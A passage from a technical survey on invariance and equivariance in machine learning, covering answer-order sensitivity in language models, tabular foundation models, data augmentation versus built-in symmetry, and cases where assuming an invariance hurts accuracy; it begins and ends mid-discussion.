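Rounding accounts for the small remaining effect of order. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. With shared position numbers and blocked attention between options, LLaVA gave the same answer in every order on 93% of questions in 16-bit arithmetic and on 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. Higher precision did not help the unmodified model.

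Making a language model ignore the order of answer options can lower its accuracy, because the inputs differ from its training data and the options can no longer influence one another's representations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that with order-independence, Llama 2 models scored at least as well on MMLU as they did with a typical order, while Llama 3 scored about as badly as it did with its worst order.

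Further training can recover the loss. Cheng and colleagues trained each modified model on about 1,600 questions to reproduce the original model's answer probabilities. The table shows averages across three small models and eight tests, which reordered options, images, worked examples, or the image and the question.

| | Average accuracy | Correct in every order | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
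| Original models | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.2% |
| Order hidden | 63.3% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Order hidden, then further training | 66.2% | 65.6% | 98.2% |

The trained models needed only one run per question. Two of the three did better than full voting, and the third did about as well. The results behind these averages vary widely. On one set of questions about photographs, hiding the order of the options lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL from 84.6% to 78.2%, and training raised it to 82.6%. Preventing the image and the question from attending to each other lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 56.5%. When Cheng and colleagues allowed attention in both directions but kept the shared numbering, its accuracy was 79.9%.

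Egressy and Stühmer trained five language models with a similar design on four multiple-choice benchmarks. This design did better than the ordinary design's average over option orders in 18 of 20 cases, and better than voting in 16. They also tested Gemma 2B with all order information removed, including word order. It answered 49% of everyday-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 80% when only the order of the options was hidden.

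### Training and prompting

Ordinary training can also make a model less sensitive to order, but it doesn't guarantee invariance. In *Seeing Is Locating*, unmodified open-weight language models gave the same answer in three random orders on 55% to 57% of questions, and versions trained further to choose among options did so on 66% to 80%. A model can learn much of this invariance without seeing shuffled options in training. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a small model trained to select an option in a single step. A version trained without shuffling changed its answer on 11.4% of 951 questions when the options were reordered.

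Reasoning at length before answering helped some models. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU by 7 points and raised its accuracy by the same amount, but left Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate about the same. Removing the letters A to D helped LLaVA, which gave the same answer in every order on 17% of questions when it chose by letter and on 61% when it chose among unlabelled options. When Paruchuri and colleagues asked Gemini-Pro to rewrite the evidence in a standard form first, its flip rate fell from 30% to 18% on difficult medical text questions but did not change on visual mathematics problems.

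### Models for tables

In a table of patients, the order of the rows, the order of the columns and the numbers that stand for the diagnoses are all arbitrary. A tabular foundation model is a transformer that reads a labelled table together with new rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced a model of this kind that treats the rows as a set.

The first TabPFN's predictions depended on the order of columns and classes. *EquiTabPFN* (2025) illustrates the problem with nine training points on a grid, each from its own class. Numbering the classes in three ways produced very different maps of predictions. According to *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025), the model did poorly on such problems unless it averaged its predictions over several reordered copies of the data.

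Later models either alternate attention across rows with attention across columns or first compress each row into one vector. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined which permutations three of these models are invariant to.

| Model | Rows | Columns | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Ignored, apart from a small marker | Mostly ignored, through training | Not ignored |
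| TabICLv2 | Ignored | Mostly ignored, through training | Not ignored |
| Mitra | Ignored | Ignored by design | Not ignored |

Reordering the columns still changed accuracy by up to 8 points on a dataset. Biloš and colleagues removed the position information for columns from TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, and average accuracy on 49 datasets barely changed. The resulting invariance is exact but covers only some permutations, because both models process columns in groups. TabPFNv2's output then stays the same when columns are swapped within a pair or whole pairs are reordered. TabICLv2 groups each column with its neighbours on a ring, so its output stays the same when the columns are shifted cyclically.

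Biloš and colleagues made predictions independent of class order by running each model once per class, asking each time whether a row belonged to that class or to any other. Accuracy did not fall, but a problem with ten classes takes ten runs.

In one experiment, building in the invariance from the start reduced accuracy. TabICLv1, an earlier version of TabICL, was trained without column positions, with an output layer that treats all classes alike, or with both changes. Accuracy was 82.9% for the original design, 82.1% and 82.6% with one change, and 80.3% with both.

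The loss may come from how the model compresses rows. Reordering a table's columns changes every row in the same way. A network that summarises each row separately, without knowing which column each value came from, also ignores reorderings that differ between rows, so it can't distinguish the row (1,0,0) from (0,1,0). If the label is the value in the first of three binary columns, such a network can classify at most six of the eight possible rows correctly. Mitra ignores column order but is as accurate as the other two models. Biloš and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem because it never compresses rows and uses the labels from the first layer.

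Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the latest TabPFN, describes a decoder that predicts a weighted average of the training labels, so reordering the classes reorders its output the same way. The full network is not exactly equivariant, because it also encodes the labels with a separate learned vector for each class. The system still averages its predictions over permuted copies of the data, and it led a standard benchmark for tabular data at its release. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) found that averaging over column orders helped TabPFNv2 less than it had helped the first version.

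### Where order carries information

If someone with 20 euros doubles the money and then spends 10, 30 euros are left, but spending 10 first and then doubling the rest leaves 20. Chen and colleagues therefore left out mathematics problems that describe a series of events. Lines of computer code also depend on order.

Order may legitimately matter for ranked documents. A search engine puts the documents it judges most relevant first, so their order is evidence about their value. A model that changes its answer when the ranking changes may be using this evidence, so some of the flips Paruchuri and colleagues counted for ranked documents may not be errors. They did exclude questions that refer to an image by its position, which removed 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset.

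The order of answer options sometimes matters. Hanna and Feng found 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", which make little sense when listed first. Models scored 12 to 23 points lower on these questions when they had to judge each option without seeing the others than when they saw all the options together. The mask that hides order is less restrictive, since the model can still compare the options when it processes the text after them.

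The rows of a table can also have a meaningful order, for example when they record daily sales. A model that ignores row order can use that order only if a column contains the date.

Set-based methods for language models require the person or program writing the prompt to mark which parts form a set. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that numbering the items within a set improved accuracy but removed the guarantee of order-independence, because the numbers reintroduce the items' order.

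## Can augmentation and scale replace built-in invariance?

Further training makes language models less sensitive to the order of answer options, but some sensitivity remains. In the simpler case of kernel regression, training on every transformed copy of the data gives exactly the same predictions as building the invariance into the kernel.

### Why the two routes agree for kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the value at an input x as

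$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x, x_i),$$

with weights α<sub>i</sub> that reproduce the training answers y<sub>i</sub> at the training inputs x<sub>i</sub>. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the two routes agree for any finite group, as long as transforming both inputs in the same way leaves the kernel's value unchanged: K(g·x, g·x′) = K(x, x′). The kernels of wide fully connected networks satisfy this for shifts and permutations, because they depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and their inner product.

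Let the α<sub>i</sub> be the weights that fit the N original examples with the averaged kernel

$$\bar K(x,x') = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} K(g\cdot x,\,x').$$

The augmented dataset has N|G| examples. Suppose we use the ordinary kernel on it and give every copy of example i the weight α<sub>i</sub>/|G|. The prediction at any copy h·x<sub>j</sub> of a training input is then

$$\sum_i\sum_{g}\frac{\alpha_i}{|G|}\,K(h\cdot x_j,\,g\cdot x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}K(g^{-1}h\cdot x_j,\,x_i) = \sum_i\alpha_i\,\bar K(x_j,x_i) = y_j.$$

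The first equality applies g<sup>−1</sup> to both inputs, which doesn't change the kernel. The second holds because g<sup>−1</sup>h runs through every transformation in the group once as g does, so the inner sum is the group average. The third holds because the α<sub>i</sub> fit the original data. These weights therefore fit every copy, and if no other weights do, regression on the copies gives these weights. The first two equalities also hold with a new input in place of h·x<sub>j</sub>, so the two methods agree on every input.

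For example, suppose an input has two numbers, the group consists of swapping them or leaving them alone, and the kernel is K(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)². The only training example is (1,0), with the answer 1. The ordinary kernel gives this example a weight of 1/4. Adding the copy (0,1) gives both examples a weight of 1/5, and the averaged kernel gives the single original example a weight of 2/5. The predictions are:

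| Method | (1,0) | (0,1) | (2,0) | (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary kernel, outputs averaged afterwards | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary kernel, trained on both copies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Averaged kernel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the outputs after training also makes the predictions invariant, but here it worsens the fit to the training example. Mei and colleagues proved that it also hardly helps in high dimensions. In the earlier case with 33,000 examples, the ordinary kernel learns little more than the linear part of the target. That part is already invariant, so averaging the outputs leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

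Regression with a kernel averaged over shifts makes the same predictions as regression on every shifted copy of the data, but it needs a much smaller table of similarities. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 1,024 cyclic shifts each, so regression on all the copies needs a table with 51.2 million rows and as many columns, while the averaged kernel needs 50,000 of each. In very wide convolutional networks, global pooling does the averaging. Li, Wang and colleagues showed that, with wrap-around edges, such a network makes the same predictions as one with a fully connected last layer trained on every cyclic shift of the data.

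In the infinite-width limit, training on shifted copies of the data can replace a convolutional network's weight sharing and pooling, but not its locality. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that averaging the kernel of a fully connected network over a group gives the kernel of a group-convolutional network whose first-layer filters are as wide as the input, and so are not local. In Favero and colleagues' theory, locality determines how fast the error falls as data are added.

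### How far the copies should move

The exact equivalence requires all cyclic shifts, including those that put a dog's head at one edge of a picture and its body at the other. Li, Wang and colleagues found that training on such unrealistic pictures can lower accuracy, so they replaced global pooling with local average pooling, which acts roughly like augmentation with shifts of at most c pixels in each direction. The best c was 12 or 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of centred pictures of clothes. With local pooling, the best kernel reached 81% on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record for a kernel. Adding horizontally flipped copies and a first layer of filters cut from training images raised this to 89%, matching AlexNet's accuracy.

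Bouyahia and colleagues derived a bound that reflects the same trade-off. They started from an existing result, which limits the expected gap between test and training error to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2R^2 I}{m}},$$

where m is the number of examples, R measures how much the loss varies, and I is the amount of information the trained weights contain about the training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, R is at most 1/2. With 10,000 examples and 100 nats of information (about 144 bits), the gap is at most 7.1%. If augmentation halves the information, the limit falls to 5%.

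Augmentation adds two terms to this bound. One grows with how much the augmented inputs differ from the originals, and the other with how sensitive the result is to the particular transformations in the training set. Bouyahia and colleagues control all three terms through the group diameter, the largest distance by which a transformation can move an input. Larger transformations reduce the information the weights hold about individual examples but increase the two added terms. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with small rotations and shifts, the bound followed the measured gap. The bound doesn't compare augmentation with built-in invariance, and an upper limit can't show that one needs fewer examples than the other.

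### Averages over many networks

A single network trained on augmented data is usually only approximately invariant. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that differ in their starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that, for infinitely wide networks, the average over all possible random starts can be exactly invariant. For such networks, a kernel determines this average at every moment of training.

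The argument uses the same property of the kernel as before. Shifting a test image three pixels to the right has the same effect on its similarities to the training images as shifting every training image three pixels to the left. The augmented training set already contains all those shifted images, with the same labels, so the shift only reorders the set, which doesn't affect the result. The average prediction is therefore the same for the shifted test image. This holds at every step of training and for any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

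The proof requires the training set to contain every example in every position. In Perin and Deny's experiment, one digit was missing one pose, so rotating the training set did not give back the same set, and the proof did not apply. Their networks failed on the missing pose.

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the assumption of infinite width and allowed training on randomly chosen copies. Their proof relies on a symmetry of the random starting weights, much as Li, Zhang and Arora's did for rotated inputs. Suppose a network trained from one set of starting weights scores a picture 0.9 when the cat is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. If we apply the same shift to the first layer's starting weights, training leads to a network with the two scores reversed. Both sets of starting weights are equally likely under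 a Gaussian distribution, so the average of the two networks' scores is 0.8 on either side, although neither network is invariant. The proof also needs a mild condition on the architecture, which ordinary designs often meet.

In practice, an ensemble is a handful of networks rather than infinitely many. The remaining dependence on position shrinks like one over the square root of the number of networks. If the scores of individual networks typically vary by 0.1 between positions, the average of 25 networks varies by about 0.02. Gerken and Kessel tested ensembles on a physical model of a magnet, pictures of clothes and microscope images of tissue, and found that even small ensembles were much closer to equivariance than their members. Nordenfors and Flinth describe their experiments with finite ensembles as supportive but inconclusive, and leave a bound on the remaining error to future work.

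An ensemble can be invariant without being accurate. For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on the squared error, the ensemble's average prediction also equals that of regression with the invariant kernel, so it gets the full reduction in training data that invariance provides. The theorem for finite networks guarantees only that the average prediction is invariant.

### One training run instead of many

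Training 25 networks takes 25 times as much computation as training one. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) looked for a way to average predictions with less computation. A Bayesian network learns a probability distribution over its weights in a single training run, and its prediction is an average over weights drawn from that distribution.

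Dong and colleagues proved that if the distribution over a network's weights is symmetric before training, gradient descent on augmented data keeps it symmetric throughout, and the average prediction is exactly equivariant. For example, in a network with one weight for each of two interchangeable inputs, a distribution that gives both weights the same mean and spread is symmetric, even though a single draw such as (1.3, 0.9) is not. The distribution must come from a family that the transformations map to itself, such as independent Gaussians when the transformations permute the weights. If the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, is not symmetric, its effect on the training error at the optimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the augmented dataset.

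In practice the network averages over T draws. The resulting error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving the bound on it takes four times as many draws. Dong and colleagues also used three methods to make the weight distribution more symmetric during training. One of them, orbit expansion, beat ordinary augmentation on both accuracy and equivariance in image classification.

### What a single network converges to

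A similar result holds for a single ordinary network. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth proved that if its weights start out exactly symmetric, training on all the transformed copies keeps them symmetric. But networks start from random weights, which are not symmetric, and the theorem doesn't imply that training will make them so. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) later showed in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* that combining augmentation with regularisation, an extra penalty in the loss, can produce an equivariant network.

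Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has two training examples, (1,0) with the answer 1 and (0,1) with the answer 3. Without assuming invariance, the weights that minimise squared error are (1, 3). If we add copies of the examples with x₁ and x₂ swapped, each input appears with both answers, and the best weights are (2, 2). Building in the invariance leaves one shared weight, whose best value is also 2. A third method adds a penalty λ(w₁ − w₂)² to the squared error on the original examples. With λ = 1 the best weights are about (1.67, 2.33), and with λ = 10 they are about (1.95, 2.05), so they approach the invariant solution without reaching it.

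*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) extended this comparison to linear networks with several layers and a narrow middle layer. The narrow layer limits which linear functions the network can compute and makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so gradient descent could in principle stop somewhere other than the best solution. Augmentation and built-in invariance have zero gradient at exactly the same functions. Apart from the best solution, these are all saddles, where the loss still decreases in some direction. The penalty adds further saddles.

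These results show that augmentation doesn't add places where training can get stuck, at least in linear networks trained on every transformed copy of each example. They concern where training can stop, so the two methods could still take very different numbers of steps. Theory for very wide convolutional networks suggests that speed should not differ much when data are plentiful. According to *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021), global pooling reduces the data needed by a factor equal to the size of the pooling window, but doesn't make training more efficient when data are unlimited.

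### Scaling up on moving objects

The most direct tests at scale concern rotations and rigid motions, because building these into a network takes far more computation than building in shifts or reorderings of points in space. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* that a transformer for sets only has to leave out position information to handle reordering, so invariant designs are the norm, and that researchers usually handle shifts by centring each molecule. In this literature, an "unconstrained" model typically lacks built-in rotational symmetry but may well have built-in symmetry to shifts and reorderings.

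*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) compares two transformers. Neither uses information about token order, so both are permutation-equivariant. Only the Geometric Algebra Transformer is also equivariant to all rotations, reflections and shifts of three-dimensional space. The task was to predict how several solid objects, with surfaces made of triangles, move as they fall and collide. Each model received the positions at two moments and had to predict them at a third. A physics simulator generated 400,000 sequences of 96 time steps.

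In one series of experiments the data were practically unlimited and the training budget varied from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. The error of both models fell as a power of the budget C:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

By these formulas, the ordinary transformer's error was 2.3 times the equivariant one's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. To match it, the ordinary transformer would have needed about 21 times as much computation at the smallest budget and 9 times at the largest. The two curves would meet at around 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but the exponents' confidence intervals overlap, so this estimate is too uncertain to mean much.

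A second series of experiments fixed the budget at 10<sup>18</sup> operations and varied the number of different training examples. With few examples, the equivariant model's lead widened substantially. Randomly rotating, reflecting and shifting the examples closed this gap completely when the ordinary model trained on them thousands of times. When data were plentiful and the ordinary model trained on each example only once, the equivariant model kept its lead. The random transformations made no difference there, since every example was already new.

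The lead in computation may not carry over to training time. Brehmer and colleagues counted the theoretical number of operations, but two of their models with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant transformer's code used the hardware especially inefficiently. A factor of ten would cancel the advantage at the largest budget. Some of the advantage may also come from something other than symmetry. The Geometric Algebra Transformer can express free flight and falling with very few weights, which Brehmer and colleagues mention as one possible reason why small versions of it do so well.

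The two designs also call for different training plans. According to the fitted formulas, the best use of ten times the compute is to double the ordinary model's size and train it for five times as long, but to make the equivariant model nearly five times as large and train it for twice as long. A comparison that gives both models the same size and schedule will therefore put at least one at a disadvantage.

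### How quickly networks learn rotations

Shen and colleagues asked how much of an ordinary model's error comes from its imperfect symmetry. They rotate an input, run the model, rotate the output back, and repeat this for many rotations. For the squared error,

$$L = L_{\text{mean}} + L_{\text{equiv}},$$

where L<sub>mean</sub> is the error of the average prediction and L<sub>equiv</sub> is the variance of the predictions around that average. If the right answer is 1 and a model predicts 1.1 in one orientation and 1.3 in another, the average of 1.2 has an error of 0.04 and the variance is 0.01. The total is 0.05, of which imperfect symmetry accounts for 20%.

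They applied this to three models of molecules without built-in rotational equivariance, all trained with random rotations. The share of the loss on held-out data fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, then rose again in some cases:

| Model and task | Early low point | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP, forces on atoms | 0.1% | 0.3% at one stage, below 0.1% at the end with large training sets |
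| Proteína, generating protein structures | 2% or less | 0.04% to 6% after a million steps, depending on the amount of noise in the input |
| VoxMol, removing noise from three-dimensional grids | 2% | 5% to 10% after 50,000 steps |

The share can rise even if the symmetry doesn't get worse, because the rest of the error keeps falling. The early drop depended on the number of training steps and hardly at all on the amount of data. For Proteína, it came 4% of the way through the first pass over the full dataset, and around the 53rd pass when Shen and colleagues trained on a thousandth of the data.

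Their explanation is that the symmetry is easier to learn than the task. They measured the condition number of each part of the loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. A high ratio slows gradient descent, because the most curved direction limits the step size and the least curved direction then needs many steps. For EScAIP, the ratio was about a million for the symmetry part and a billion for the rest. The symmetry part also had the lower ratio for Proteína, by a factor of 100, and for VoxMol, by a factor of 10. These measurements cover only some of the weights, early in training.

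Even if symmetry error is a small share of the total error, building in the symmetry could still bring a large gain. Mei and colleagues' ordinary kernel has almost no symmetry error once it has learned the linear part of the target, yet the invariant kernel does far better with the same data because it also learns the quadratic part. Shen and colleagues trained their models with augmentation, which removes the difference between the two kinds of kernel but perhaps not between real networks. A model that has learned the symmetry well may still have learned the rest of the task more slowly than one with the symmetry built in. This probably explains why Shen and colleagues' result is compatible with Brehmer and colleagues' factor of two.

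Shen and colleagues report that rotation-equivariant models can run 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary ones, partly because programmers have put less work into optimising them. An ordinary model that loses only 2% to imperfect symmetry but trains ten times faster may well reach a lower error in the same number of hours.

### Symmetries that training did not supply

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined PET, a transformer that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. After 2,000 passes through a varied dataset of molecules and materials, its median symmetry error was 10% of its total error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. These ratios compare the sizes of the errors, whereas Shen and colleagues compared squared errors. Squaring the ratios gives very roughly 1%, 10% and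 7%, in the same range as theirs.

PET acquired its symmetries abruptly. For roughly the first 20 passes, its force outputs mostly stayed the same when the molecule rotated, then they switched to rotating with it. Stresses change under rotation in a more complicated way, and part of that pattern appeared only after about 200 passes.

Two harder targets show how much this depends on the starting design. The first was a number that changes sign when the molecule is mirrored. Computing it requires multiplying three directions together, and PET's early layers contain almost no such products. On 1,000 slightly distorted copies of a single small molecule, PET made no progress for about 120 passes and then learned the task quickly. The second target was a component of the electron density that varies very finely with direction. PET's error on it did not fall in 2,000 passes, and the network ended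 up predicting values close to zero.

Domina and colleagues solved the second problem by replacing the directions between atoms in the input with functions that vary more finely with angle. The network still failed with functions up to order 2, but it learned the target with orders up to 4 or 8. The change adds very little computation, but it only helps the network learn and doesn't make it equivariant.

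Some physicists need models to respect symmetries more exactly than a small average error ensures. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored models of atomic forces on how well they respect symmetries, where 1 is best. Models with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98, mostly 1.000. PET and two other unconstrained families scored close to 0, so this test is evidently much stricter than comparing a model's symmetry error with its overall error. The paper recommends adding rotated copies to the training data and using the score to check whether they helped.

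The same tests included models that have rotations built in but must learn mirror symmetry from data. Although these models were built the same way, some learned the symmetry to the limit of the computer's precision and others failed. Training set size alone did not predict which would succeed.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The best-known evidence on shifts comes from image classifiers. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in versions with 86, 307 and 632 million weights, pretrained on up to 300 million photographs. ResNets performed better after pretraining on smaller datasets, but the transformer overtook them as the dataset grew (*Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, 2025). Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases", meaning assumptions built into the architecture.

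The comparison is narrower than this phrase suggests. A vision transformer still shares weights across patches, so the main property it gives up is locality. The result doesn't show that a fully connected network, which has neither property, would catch up if trained on enough photographs.

Later work also weakened the result. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient architectures, notes that ResNets reach similar accuracy when trained with modern methods. It also describes DeiT, a vision transformer that Hugo Touvron and colleagues designed to do well without enormous datasets. DeiT learned partly from the predictions of a convolutional network with 84 million weights, so it may have learned some of what its architecture lacked from that network.

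*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how equivariant 410 image classifiers are to small transformations. Larger models, larger datasets and better training methods improved equivariance more than Zhang's blurring, which was designed for this purpose. But the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for images unlike the training data. This fits Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks' predictions changed most often on atypical photographs.

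Recent comparisons mostly start from pretrained models, which makes the effect of architecture hard to isolate. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) repeats the usual summary of earlier work, that convolutional networks do better when data for training or pretraining are limited and transformers do better when they are plentiful. But pretraining can remove the transformers' disadvantage on small datasets. In *SpiderNets* (2025), models learned from a few hundred labelled pictures to predict how much fear an image of a spider would cause. The two with the lowest error were DINOv2, a transformer, and ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, both pretrained on large image collections.

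*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) found the same pattern as earlier work, this time on small images of individual cells. A custom vision transformer improved steadily with more labelled data and eventually beat all the large pretrained models in the comparison, but it had no such advantage when labelled data was scarce. The paper attributes part of this success to the transformer's weaker shift invariance, since the position of a structure within a cell image may help with diagnosis. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it because transformers and convolutional networks differ in too many other ways.

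## When does assuming an invariance do harm?

A network that ignores position can't use it where it helps, as it may in images of cells. Assuming an invariance can do harm if the target function is not invariant, if the target is invariant but some transformed versions of an input are more common in the data than others, or if the invariance is only approximate.

### When the target is not invariant

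Suppose the label of a binary string of length four is its first digit. A shift-invariant network must give the same answer for every cyclic shift of a string, so the best it can do is choose the more common label among those shifts.

| Orbit of | Strings starting with 1 | Strings starting with 0 | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0001 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0011 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
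| 0101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If all sixteen strings are equally common, the network gets at least 5 of them wrong, or 31%, whatever its size and however many examples it trains on. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved the general formula. The error of an invariant classifier is at least

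$$\sum_{O}\Big(p(O) - \max_y\, p(O,y)\Big),$$

where p(O) is the probability that an input falls in orbit O, and p(O, y) the probability that it falls in O and has the label y. An invariant function that picks the most common label in every orbit reaches this floor exactly.

If the answers are numbers and the error is squared, the floor is the average variance of the target within an orbit:

$$\sum_O p(O)\,\mathrm{Var}_O(f).$$

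If the task is to give the position of the 1 in 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, an invariant model must give the same answer for all four. The best such answer is 2.5, with a mean squared error of 1.25.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that was invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. On printed digits, the formula limits the invariant network's accuracy to 90%, because 6 and 9 make up a fifth of the data and the network must get half of them wrong. Its actual accuracy was slightly higher, at 92.5%, probably because a 9 turned upside down is not exactly a 6 in every font. It recognised 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s, while the ordinary network recognised about 95% of each. On handwritten digits, the invariant network also lost accuracy on 2 and 5, which resemble each other's mirror images, and on 4 and 7. Its accuracy on 2s was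 91.8%, against 98.6% for the ordinary network.

The error floor also predicted a robot's performance on a mix of two tasks. One was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, which a controller with built-in mirror symmetry can't do reliably because it can't tell left from right. The other was to stack the objects, where the symmetry is correct. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the controller can succeed in at most a fraction 0.5 + 0.5c of cases, and its measured success rate closely followed this limit.

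Shift invariance also sets a minimum error when the answer depends on absolute position. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained networks to report the coordinates of a single white pixel, placed in any of 56 columns and 56 rows of a 64 by 64 image. These images are all shifts of one another, so an exactly shift-invariant network must give the same answer for all of them, with a typical error of at least 16 pixels in each direction. Convolutional networks can do better in practice because image borders and fully connected layers provide information about position. One with 85,000 weights was accurate to within half a pixel when training and test positions were mixed at random, but it failed completely when tested on a quarter of the image left out of training.

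Liu and colleagues' remedy, CoordConv, adds two channels to a layer's input that hold each pixel's row and column number. A network with 900 weights then solved the task on both splits. They also tested the reverse task, in which the network receives two coordinates and has to mark the pixel there. Ordinary convolutional networks reached at most 86% on positions scattered among the training positions, after more than an hour of training. A network with CoordConv reached 100% in 10 to 20 seconds. If training sets the weights on the two new channels to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution, so the network can keep shift equivariance or give it up. On Atari, CoordConv raised scores substantially in some games and never lowered them significantly.

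### When the data favour some members of an orbit

The floor depends on which inputs occur. If only the sorted strings 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111 occur, each orbit has at most one member in the data, so the floor for the first-digit task is zero. The shift-invariant rule "answer 1 if all digits are 1" is correct on all five. Assuming the invariance can still do harm by ruling out an easier rule.

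Wang, Zhu and colleagues give an example with four points in three dimensions. Their arrangement is equivalent to this one:

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | + |
| (−1, −1, 1) | + |
| (1, −1, −1) | − |
| (−1, 1, −1) | − |

The sign of the third coordinate gives the label, and a linear classifier can use it. A classifier that is invariant to reversing this sign must rely on the first two coordinates. The label is the sign of their product, which no linear classifier can compute, so an invariant linear classifier gets at most three points right. In a robot task built on the same principle, shades of grey distinguished the left side of the workspace from the right. The mirror-symmetric controller had to learn the shades and succeeded 71.5% of the time, while an ordinary network could distinguish left from right directly and succeeded 99.5% of the time.

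Lawrence and colleagues studied how common such lopsided data are and when they matter. Their test, in which a small network tries to tell original inputs from randomly transformed ones, has a simple theoretical optimum. If an orbit has r members with probabilities θ₁ to θ<sub>r</sub>, the best possible accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\min\Big(\frac{1}{r},\,\theta_i\Big).$$

Suppose an object appears upright 70% of the time and in each of three other poses 10% of the time. A classifier shown equal numbers of original images and copies turned at random to one of the four poses can tell them apart with at most 72.5% accuracy. On MNIST with quarter turns, a trained classifier reached 86.9%, close to the 87.5% expected if every digit were upright.

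They then compared networks on four datasets, again for rotations. The table gives accuracy for MNIST and ModelNet40 (higher is better) and the average error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment for the other two (lower is better). The last column gives the results when they rotated only the test data.

| Dataset | Asymmetry test | Ordinary training | Training with rotated copies | Equivariant network | Ordinary training, rotated test |
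|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| ModelNet40 | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% | 16.9% |
| QM9 molecules | 98.3% | 275 | 245 | 131 | 471 |
| QM7b molecules | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 41 | 161 |

In all four datasets, some orientations are much more common than others, but assuming symmetry did serious harm only on ModelNet40. The difference may depend on how well orientation predicts the label. Lawrence and colleagues tested this by predicting the label from the orientation alone. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5%, against 8.9% after random rotation, so an object's orientation gives some information about its class. For three properties of QM9 molecules, orientation lowered the error by only 2% to 5%.

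This explains why symmetry did no harm on the molecules, but not why it helped. One hypothesis is that small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when whole molecules are aligned. On small neighbourhoods from QM9 molecules, the asymmetry test scored only 65.9%. Lawrence and colleagues did not establish that this local variety in orientation causes the benefit.

Assuming invariance to reordering can cause the same problem. The order in which a text file lists a crystal's atoms has no physical meaning, yet Nate Gruver and colleagues found that shuffling it made a language model worse at generating new crystals. Lawrence and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the original lists from shuffled ones, and it was right 95% of the time. The lists evidently followed a convention that the language model could learn and that shuffling destroyed.

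### Why an invariant target is not enough

Lawrence and colleagues analysed the effect mathematically for linear regression with an invariant target. Averaging a fitted model over the group can increase its expected error if inputs are not equally likely in every position. Suppose the target gives the same weight to two independent inputs, whose variances are 19 and 1, and there are 23 noisy examples. With noise of variance σ², the expected errors are:

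| Method | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.10σ² |
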